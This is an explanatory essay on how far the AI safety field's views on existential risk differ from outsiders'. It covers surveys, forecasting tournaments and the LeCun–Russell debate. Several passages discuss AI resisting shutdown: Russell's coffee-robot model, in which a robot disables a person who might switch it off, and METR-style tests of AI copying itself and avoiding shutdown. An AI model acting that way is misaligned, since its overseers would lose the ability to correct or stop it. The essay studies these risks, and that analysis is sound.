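McLean chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, which probably made the field look more divided than it is. But nobody from MIRI was available, so the most pessimistic part of the field was not represented, although several interviewees criticised MIRI's work. Everyone he approached also already accepted, at least to some extent, that AI poses an existential risk, so the interviews cannot show whether anyone in the field rejects that premise.

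Individual estimates of the risk of catastrophe also vary widely. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave more than a 10% chance of extinction within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving put it at about 50% without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Nanda and Irving gave their estimates in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits the series is unrepresentative because it found people through its own contacts and safety staff were overrepresented.

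With Belrose's estimates included, these figures run from a few percent to 70%, so by the spread test the field isn't narrow about p(doom). They also overlap heavily with estimates from outside the field. The median respondent to AI Impacts' latest survey gave 10%, the same as Hubinger, and a quarter gave at least 25%. But the two groups are further apart than these figures make them look, because Hubinger's 10% covers only the next decade, while AI Impacts' general question has no time limit. Someone who expects high-level machine intelligence in 2042 could give 10% over all time and a much lower figure for the next ten years.

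### Views that are rarer inside the field

An opinion meets the absence test if many informed outsiders hold it and almost nobody in the field does. Doubt about today's methods is common outside the field, but it doesn't meet the test because some people in the field share it. Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought a fundamental breakthrough necessary. Within the field, four of McLean's interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be quite unlike current systems. One of them, Adam Gleave, pointed out that developers will eventually run out of training data.

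The belief that AGI is a distant concern is a better candidate. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. The safety researchers' average was 1.86, so if there were seven of them, at most two could have agreed. Even insiders who doubt that language models will lead to AGI may not expect a long wait. Daniel Filan, one of the doubters in *Big Picture AI Safety*, said it would be "pretty weird if we were more than a hundred years away". The belief that AGI is impossible is rare almost everywhere, and only 3.9% of the Cybernews respondents held it.

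The clearest gap may be over the off switch, which about a third of Field's respondents trusted and apparently none of the safety researchers did. One practical reason for doubting it is that engineers design data centres to keep running through power cuts and similar failures, which Ben Cottier told McLean makes research into off switches worthwhile. An outsider might reply that companies turn off software every day. This disagreement suits the test because people can examine the claim without agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

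The view that AI should advance faster also seems rare within AI safety. A third of AI Impacts' respondents preferred faster progress, while the safety researchers in Field's survey mostly wanted society to build AGI "eventually, but not soon". Three of McLean's interviewees opposed campaigns for a pause, and Belrose favoured open-source AI, but neither position amounts to wanting faster progress overall. Belrose argued that open-source models might even slow progress by taking revenue from companies such as OpenAI.

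Outsiders have also moved towards the field on some questions. In the 2016 survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), AI researchers judged the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly. Half put the chance that it is broadly correct at 40% or less, and only 29% put it above 60%. Ten years later, according to Playtech, 26.2% of the Cybernews respondents thought AI could already improve itself with little human help, and another 21.4% expected this within two years. The questions differ, since a machine might improve itself slowly, but the idea of self-improving AI, once peculiar to a small group, no longer looks unusual. This weakens the absence test over time, because fewer opinions will be missing from the field if outsiders adopt its views, whether or not those views are correct.

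### Who replies, and to which question

About 90% of the people Field and AI Impacts invited didn't respond, and those who did may not be typical. AI Impacts found that 51% of its respondents gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up only about 34% of those invited, because (2 × 0.34) / (2 × 0.34 + 0.66) is about 51%. If they were half as likely to reply, the true share would be about 68%.

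AI Impacts has checked for nonresponse bias. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) reports that most groups responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. This is reassuring about differences between groups that AI Impacts could identify before anyone answered, but it cannot rule out a difference in opinion, because nobody knows what the nonrespondents think. Researchers at the leading AI companies, whose absence matters particularly, are probably underrepresented in the latest sample because their employers now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used.

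An event at Harvard shows how much self-selection can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk before the event was between 40% and 60%, against 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The question was adapted from AI Impacts' survey, but the organisers had added a condition about "unimpeded" progress and asked people to pick a range rather than give a number, and AI had advanced in the meantime. Still, people who chose to attend an event on AI risk were probably far more worried than those who didn't. Surveys of safety researchers face a stronger version of this problem, because people usually join the field after deciding that the risk is serious.

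Small changes in a question's wording can also produce large changes in the answers. AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 as the even-chance date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their estimate for when AI could fully automate every occupation was 2098. If the first date covers all tasks, the second should not be 56 years later, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Someone could quote the earlier date to argue that AI researchers agree with the safety field, or the later one to argue that they don't.

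Answers about extinction have been more stable. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, everyone who finished the 2023 survey answered two of four versions of a question about outcomes of that kind. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. However, the definition of catastrophe varies widely between surveys.

| Survey | What counts as a catastrophe | Period | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
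| AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None in the general question | 51% gave at least a 10% chance |
| Delphi study, 2025 | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2025–2030 | Experts gave more than a 10% chance for 18 of 24 risks |
| Cybernews, 2026 | A catastrophe that AI causes | This century | Over 40% gave at least a 10% chance |

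The Delphi result sounds the most alarming, but it would count a cyberattack that cost companies $100 billion, which is far short of an existential catastrophe. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used a threshold between the two. It asked its panel about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to a *Bloomberg* report carried by Insider.gr.

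People also misstate survey results when they repeat them. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Aaron Scher of MIRI as saying on television that the median AI researcher sees something like "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The survey question included permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. Wladawsky-Berger wrote that the Forecasting Research Institute's average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute had asked experts what share of the panel would later say that the world most resembled its rapid scenario. An expert who was sure that progress would be slower might still expect 23% of colleagues to disagree. A critic noticed the error, and the institute's *Introducing LEAP* records the correction.

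Surveys are hard to compare partly because they define AGI differently. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% of researchers said that AGI already exists, by which they meant a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person. The typical expert doesn't expect AGI until the middle of the century under the Forecasting Research Institute's more demanding definition. A safety researcher and a skeptic could therefore give different dates for AGI while agreeing about what AI can do now.

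Some people reject the question itself. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that claims about extinction can't be proved or disproved. A numerical estimate of catastrophe also would not capture the views of two of Field's respondents, one of whom said the real danger was corporations using AI unethically, and the other that it was slow harm to society from things like fake news and inequality.

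Many of McLean's interviewees also disliked giving a probability, but for a different reason. They thought a precise number wouldn't help anyone reduce the danger, and that what matters is that it isn't zero. A survey would record no answer from them or from Khlaaf, even though she doubts the number means anything and they have already decided it is high enough to act on.

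## Forecasting experiments that paired skeptics with worried experts

Having worried experts argue for weeks with capable people who don't share their worry is a harder test of the field's premises than a survey, where respondents answer alone and don't have to defend their numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice, in a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller, more intensive study in 2023. The skeptics, most of them superforecasters, thought AI was very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe this century, but they did not think the question was badly posed.

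### The tournament of 2022

In 2021 the economist Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, whose research had identified the superforecasters, applied for a grant to study long-range risks to humanity. Toby Ord had recently published his own estimates of those risks, and many people cited them. But Karger said in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that these were one person's estimates and that nobody had systematically asked a large group.

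The resulting Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Each person first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed and revised their forecasts in separate teams. Next, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in total.

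Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers paid participants mainly for writing explanations that their teammates voted the most useful, forecasting nearer events accurately, and correctly guessing what other participants would forecast. The organisers hoped that skill at guessing others' forecasts might be an early sign of whose long-range forecasts to trust.

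They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. The table gives each group's median estimates. In rows about AI or nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
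| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | Almost the same |

The last row rules out one simple explanation, that experts exaggerate every danger or handle small probabilities badly. The two groups agreed where the historical record gives a reasonable guide, but disagreed about events that have never happened.

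The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Karger thinks the cause might be a general belief about how fragile the world is. If so, some of the disagreement over AI risk has little to do with AI, and arguments about AI would not resolve it.

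The groups were much closer on what AI would be able to do. Experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and superforecasters expected it in 2060. Experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. They disagreed more about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any one year before 2100. Experts gave this a 25% chance and superforecasters 2–3%. Superforecasters apparently expected companies and governments to adopt very capable AI gradually.

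The organisers later asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to 1%, a third of the estimate the AI experts had given without that assumption. So doubt about AGI explains part of the gap, but the two groups also disagreed about how dangerous AGI would be.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Over the four months, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, even though the superforecasters moved slightly away from the experts. The experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

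Karger doesn't put much weight even on this limited convergence, because news about AI safety during the tournament may have reassured the experts. Dropouts are another possible cause. A commenter on the institute's announcement gave the dropout rate as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If the most worried experts were more likely to drop out, the experts' median forecast could fall even if no one changed their mind.

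Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, gave his own explanation for the stalemate in an account that Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and he wanted to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, though he met only some of the 169 participants. He wrote that many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

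McCluskey did change another participant's mind on a narrower point. The participant thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand causes, so McCluskey pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation. The participant then accepted that the problem might be solvable, but probably had other doubts that the two never discussed.

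Other participants said the format made real argument difficult. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject in the meantime. This participant's dozen or so teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, saw an expert cite Ord's estimates and a superforecaster reply that these were one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. The two went back and forth without making progress.

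Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering psychological explanation. They write that the stalemate is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where they would never be proved wrong, than if they were carefully weighing faint clues about the distant future. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the next few years. Those believers also overestimated how high other people's long-range estimates of AI risk would be.

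The first finding also has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it far exceeds human ability could make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100 without contradiction. The second finding is harder to explain away, and it bears directly on whether the range of views is narrow. People who overestimate how much others share their alarm may have been talking mostly to people who share it. That doesn't mean the alarm is mistaken, since a person can misjudge other people's opinions about AI and still be right about AI itself.

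Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%. After considering whether to defer to the tournament, he lowered his estimate to 20–25%. Alexander didn't go lower because the superforecasters' objections, as McCluskey described them, sounded like ones he had already heard and rejected. He also joked, with some justification, that the experts and superforecasters had declined to defer to each other.

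### How the wording changes small probabilities

The institute also put the extinction questions to several hundred members of the public whom it recruited online. Their median estimates, 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, were between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The institute then showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities and asked again. Their median for extinction from AI dropped to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

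The list may have helped people who had no sense of the difference between 2% and one in a million. It may also have simply lowered their answers. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest remaining number, as if they only meant "very unlikely."

When Karger was interviewed in 2024, his team had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. An institute employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the two groups' estimates for AI differ by a factor of about eight, so even a tiny fraction of the effect seen in the public could matter. The spread test is therefore unreliable for very small probabilities, since two people who both mean "I doubt it" could write down 1% and 0.001%.

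### The accuracy check of 2025

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores that September, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises them. Four of the questions concerned the test performance of AI systems. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

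| Result that occurred | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. Earlier evidence of this came from their forecasts for the most expensive AI training run by 2024. Superforecasters expected it to cost $35 million, and experts expected about $65 million. In July 2023, Astral Codex Ten cited a leak that put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million, and Karger later expected both forecasts to prove too low.

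A neutral observer could use the four results to decide whose view of AI progress to trust. Each result favours the experts by the ratio of the probabilities the two groups gave it. The ratios are 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7, which would multiply to odds of about 65 to one if the results were independent. They are not, because a forecaster who underrated language models in 2022 would probably have missed on every test the models later did well on. The four results together may be little stronger evidence than one alone, which would give odds of between two and four to one.

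The experts' advantage disappeared when the institute counted all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Superforecasters came closer on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both areas, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology.

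Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. A person who generally expects little change will score well on such questions, but that expectation was least accurate for AI.

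These scores do not help settle the argument about AI risk, because the institute found correlations close to zero between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-range risk. Participants who were very worried about AI and those who were hardly worried had given similar forecasts for the next few years, so the outcomes could not show which group was right. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will by then have said that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

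### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In April and May 2023, the institute organised an adversarial collaboration, a study that people with opposing views design or carry out together, to find out why the two sides in the tournament had hardly changed their views. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report recruiting 11 people worried about AI and 11 who were not, choosing them because they disagreed strongly. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. Their main task was to work out what they disagreed about, so the study addressed several of the complaints about the tournament.

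Existential catastrophe here meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive. This definition is so narrow that a permanent AI takeover that left a billion people living under AI control would probably not count, although many people in the safety field would call it an existential catastrophe. One reader of the study objected on similar grounds, giving estimates close to the concerned group's for extremely bad outcomes but thinking extinction perhaps five times less likely.

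| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |

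The concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% probably wasn't a success for the skeptics' arguments. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because officials and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The study had no comparison group of worried experts who did not take part in the eight-week debate, so nobody can separate the debate's effect from that of the news.

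Misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate either. Participants spent 25 to 100 hours each on the project, and both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so it is also hard to blame the disagreement on a lack of exposure to those arguments. Karger saw no evidence that people who still disagreed after that much time would agree after 1,000 hours.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

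Rosenberg and colleagues hoped that the two sides disagreed because they expected different things in the near future. If so, there would be cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view on the disputed issue, and the participants could wait for the answers. The researchers asked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030 and measured how useful each would be.

Their measure is the value of information, which is how much a person should expect the answer to change their belief. In their example, a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. Some event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the participant's estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, equals the present one:

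20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

The average expected change must be zero, because a person who expected their estimate to rise on average would already have a reason to raise it. But there is a 20% chance that the estimate will fall by 18.8 points and an 80% chance that it will rise by 4.7, so the participant should still expect it to move by about 7.5 points in one direction or the other.

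Rosenberg and colleagues compare this with learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. On their measure, a question like the one in the example is worth 5–10% as much. At least half the participants in each group found a question at least that good. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had applied the measure to AI forecasts before, so they found it hard to say whether 5–10% is a lot.

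A question can be informative to both sides without bringing them together, so the researchers also calculated the value of discrimination, which is how much an answer should narrow or widen the gap between two people. One of the best questions was whether METR, or a similar body, would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. For the median pair of participants, its answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, about 5%.

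This figure is a forecast of how far two people will converge by 2030, based on what they said in 2023. It is small partly because of arithmetic, so it doesn't prove that either side is closed-minded. If a skeptic puts the risk at 0.1% and would raise it to 20% if some event occurred, the skeptic can give that event a chance of at most 0.5%, because the skeptic's possible future estimates must average out to 0.1%. Any event that would convert a skeptic must therefore be one the skeptic is almost sure won't happen, so it adds very little to the expected change. The Forecasting Research Institute made a similar point when it published the study, saying that if one question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

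The skeptics' answers about METR follow this pattern. They gave such a finding about a 1% chance, according to Karger, and said that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. This tenfold increase would still leave them far below 20%. Without the finding, their estimate would be roughly 0.09%. The concerned group also took the test seriously, but would learn more if evaluators found nothing, because several more years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing.

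Otherwise their cruxes differed. The concerned group wanted to know about progress in alignment research, and whether at least two great powers would fight a declared war for a year or more by 2030, which might set off a race to build more powerful AI. The skeptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group expected to learn much about the danger from AI's economic effects in the next few years or its progress on many common abilities, though much of the public argument about AI is about these subjects.

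Another strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect this is a sensible use of information, since a trusted colleague who changes position has probably learned something, but they acknowledge that people may also just follow their friends. Either way, members of each group are less independent of one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

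### What the two sides agreed on

Both groups were about 90% confident that powerful AI, meaning systems that outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, would exist by 2100. If a catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing each group's final risk estimate by its confidence in powerful AI gives the risk once it exists. This is about 0.13% for the skeptics (0.12% / 0.90) and 23% for the concerned group (20% / 0.88). The division is only rough because these are medians of different answers, but almost none of the gap comes from doubt that the technology will arrive.

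The skeptics expected powerful AI this century but did not expect AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future until 2450, 405 years later than the concerned group did. Some skeptics argued that machines would also need strong physical abilities to do great harm, and that many less common tasks would still need people. The institute said it had not explained the gap between the skeptics' two dates. The question about displacement was also vague. One reader asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people chose to follow AI advisers that truly served their interests.

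The two groups' forecasts over a thousand years were close. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, misaligned AI halving the population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10. Spread evenly, the skeptics' risk would be about 3.5% a century. Many skeptics said their estimates were worryingly high, and one thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

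Karger wonders whether he and his colleagues focused on the wrong disagreement, since people whose estimates differ tenfold might support many of the same laws. Neither experiment tested this. Agreement seems likely on measures such as testing AI systems before release, and less likely on a pause, which has little appeal to someone who expects humans to remain in charge until 2450.

The groups also reasoned differently about matters that have nothing to do with AI. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and inferred that a more intelligent newcomer is bad for everyone else. Richards and colleagues reject that inference. Skeptics also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and wanted demonstrations. These habits of reasoning are older than the AI debate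 and probably harder to change than a forecast, so they may explain more of the continued disagreement than any particular claim about AI.

### Who took part, and who did not

Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts whom staff at Open Philanthropy and members of the wider effective altruism community had suggested. Open Philanthropy also paid for the study. Rosenberg and colleagues thank Eli Lifland and Nick Beckstead, among others, for comments on the report. Both have long been involved in the arguments over AI risk and longtermism.

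Open Philanthropy spends money on AI safety, yet the study it paid for reported that a selected group of worried experts had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that the funder bought the result. But Open Philanthropy's contacts determined which version of the worried case the skeptics heard. Each side had only 11 people, all chosen for their strong views, so the difference between 25% and 0.1% doesn't show how opinion is distributed among experts or forecasters in general.

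Selection affected the tournament too. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not enter because they thought the experts were simply wrong about these risks and did not expect to enjoy forecasting them. Karger also suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they would rather spend the time reducing the danger. According to a passage of the tournament report that one commenter quoted, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. The two groups' disagreement was therefore partly between people inside and outside that movement's social circle, which makes it a better test of the field's premises than an argument among insiders.

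Some other generalist forecasters gave higher estimates. In the summer of 2022, the public forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 30%, while the tournament's superforecasters put it at 9%. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this may be because Metaculus is especially popular with people already concerned about existential risk. A commenter on the tournament pointed out that some of the forecasters with the best recent records also give higher estimates for AI than the average superforecaster, but warned that the sample was tiny and that these forecasters move in overlapping communities.

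Skill at forecasting elections and gold prices does not give someone detailed knowledge of neural networks. A superforecaster can point out that predictions of dramatic change are usually wrong, but may be less able to explain why a particular line of research will stall. Prominent critics from machine learning, who claim to know why, were largely missing from these experiments. McCluskey met nobody in the tournament he recognised as a real expert in machine learning, and the collaboration's skeptic group had only two places for domain experts of any kind.

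## Public exchanges with machine learning skeptics

Few prominent critics from machine learning took part in the forecasting experiments, but several have argued with worried researchers in public. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on machine learning. LeCun thinks an accidental AI catastrophe is very unlikely. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, think the danger that worries AI safety researchers is remote, and also that people who worry about it usually pose the question badly.

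### The coffee robot

In 2019 LeCun, then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument that the article started on Facebook. One commenter objected that the worry rests on instrumental convergence, which doesn't require such a drive.

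Stuart Russell put this as a small mathematical model. A robot earns a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and nothing for anything else. A person nearby might switch it off first, with probability p, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot earns 1 − p on average if it ignores the button and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is better whenever p is above zero, even though the robot was not given the goal of surviving.

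LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world, where designers are clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and stupid enough to give it a goal without safeguards. If the designers subtract a penalty, H, for harming a person, pressing the button earns 1 − H, so the robot leaves it alone when H is greater than p. LeCun compared omitting such a term to building a car without brakes. He said that if the safeguards failed, people could add new ones, attack the machine physically, or build a specialised machine to stop it.

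Zador added that killing people is a poor strategy for a robot, since other people would retaliate. He argued that a robot powerful enough not to fear retaliation would have endless other ways to protect itself, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off.

The penalty in the model prevents only one kind of harm. Another participant, Richard Mallah, replied that there are too many kinds to write each into a machine's objective, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to release AI before it is safe enough. LeCun then said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this proved his point, because the company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people.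 LeCun thought the episode was unremarkable, since the company had noticed the side effects and dealt with them. The case supports Russell's view that people easily choose bad objectives, and LeCun's view that they correct them. However, Facebook's software had no way to resist correction, and Russell is worried about machines that could.

LeCun and Russell also disagreed about whether anyone could create an existential threat by accident. LeCun said people would have to design one deliberately. Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since societies created fossil-fuel companies to make profits, not to endanger humanity.

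Bengio, who mostly acted as mediator, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk. Neither side had given a number, but if Bengio was right, they disagreed partly about how much risk is tolerable.

LeCun eventually listed points on which he and Russell might agree. He wrote that nobody can foresee every effect of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change a machine's objectives and must do so when harm appears. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful machine whose objectives nobody could change. Readers in the safety field noticed that several of his safeguards, such as limiting an AI to a single task or making it accept correction, resemble their own research projects. They thought these safeguards were much harder to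 achieve than he did.

LeCun was also willing to discuss superintelligent machines, though he did not concede that anyone knew how to build them. He wrote that until someone had at least the beginnings of a design, they were "arguing about the sex of angels." Russell replied that the details didn't matter, because the problem would arise for any sufficiently capable system that pursued a fixed objective. Neither man said he had changed his mind.

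### Bengio's change of position

Bengio changed his position over the next four years. In 2019 he expected machines of this kind to be some way off, thought that current ideas might lead to solutions, and wanted to distinguish the discussion from the Terminator scenarios in the media. On 22 June 2023 he joined the physicist Max Tegmark in arguing that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against the motion. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* describes the event, which sold out Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall.

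According to viewers, Tegmark emphasised how much damage AI could do compared with other technologies, while Mitchell called talk of extinction ungrounded speculation and pointed out that fears about technology had often been exaggerated. Critics of the worried side complained that it never explained in detail how extinction would happen. Mitchell's argument has a similar weakness, because a record of exaggerated fears is a reason to start with a low estimate of the risk but can't show that a particular fear is wrong.

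Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The opponents gained four percentage points by the end. According to the blog Global Nerdy, this made them the winners, although a clear majority still supported the motion. The voting system failed at the end, and some people may not have voted by email afterwards, so the gain could partly reflect who replied. Even an accurate count would give only the net change, which would be the same whether 4% of the audience switched to the opponents and nobody switched away, or 14% switched to them and 10% switched away.

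People with very different beliefs could also vote the same way on the motion. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction could reasonably say that it poses an existential threat, and so could someone who thinks the chance is 90%. The vote is therefore a poor measure of how worried the audience was.

The most recent exchange between Bengio and LeCun dates from about February 2026. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reports that Bengio told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without having any goals, since goals could give them dangerous drives. The post describes his dispute with LeCun as one over whether AI should have goals, but argues that the greater danger is AI improving faster than people's ability to govern it. This second-hand account is weak evidence of what either man said, but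 it fits the 2019 thread, in which LeCun thought that people could safely give machines goals as long as they could modify them. At the time, Bengio hoped that machines could learn moral values as part of their objectives, so he seems to have grown more doubtful about goals as well as about AI in general.

His case shows that a leading machine learning researcher can come to share the safety field's worry. It isn't evidence that the Facebook argument persuaded him, because AI advanced a great deal between 2019 and 2023. His case also complicates later comparisons of the two camps. Skeptics who change their minds stop counting as skeptics, so those still available to debate are disproportionately people the arguments haven't persuaded.

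### Does capability lead to power?

LeCun mainly disputes the claim that powerful machines would turn on people. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) dispute an earlier step, the claim that improving AI in a laboratory quickly makes it powerful in the world. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It came out on 15 April, the same month as *AI 2027*, and many people treated the two as opposites.

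Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to social change into four stages. Developers improve AI models, companies turn the models into useful products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt to them. Each stage has its own speed limits. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although its drawbacks are obvious.

Suppose, for illustration, that the four stages take two, three, five and ten years, or 20 years in total. If AI made research ten times faster, the first stage would shrink to about ten weeks, but the whole process would still take 18.2 years. A sudden acceleration of AI research would therefore change the world much less than *AI 2027* predicts, unless it also sped up the other stages.

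AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that superintelligent AI could help its developers overcome obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. The team expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to emerge with abilities that make the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe irrelevant. Both teams reject the idea of a single discontinuous jump, but the AI Futures Project says continuous progress can still be extremely fast.

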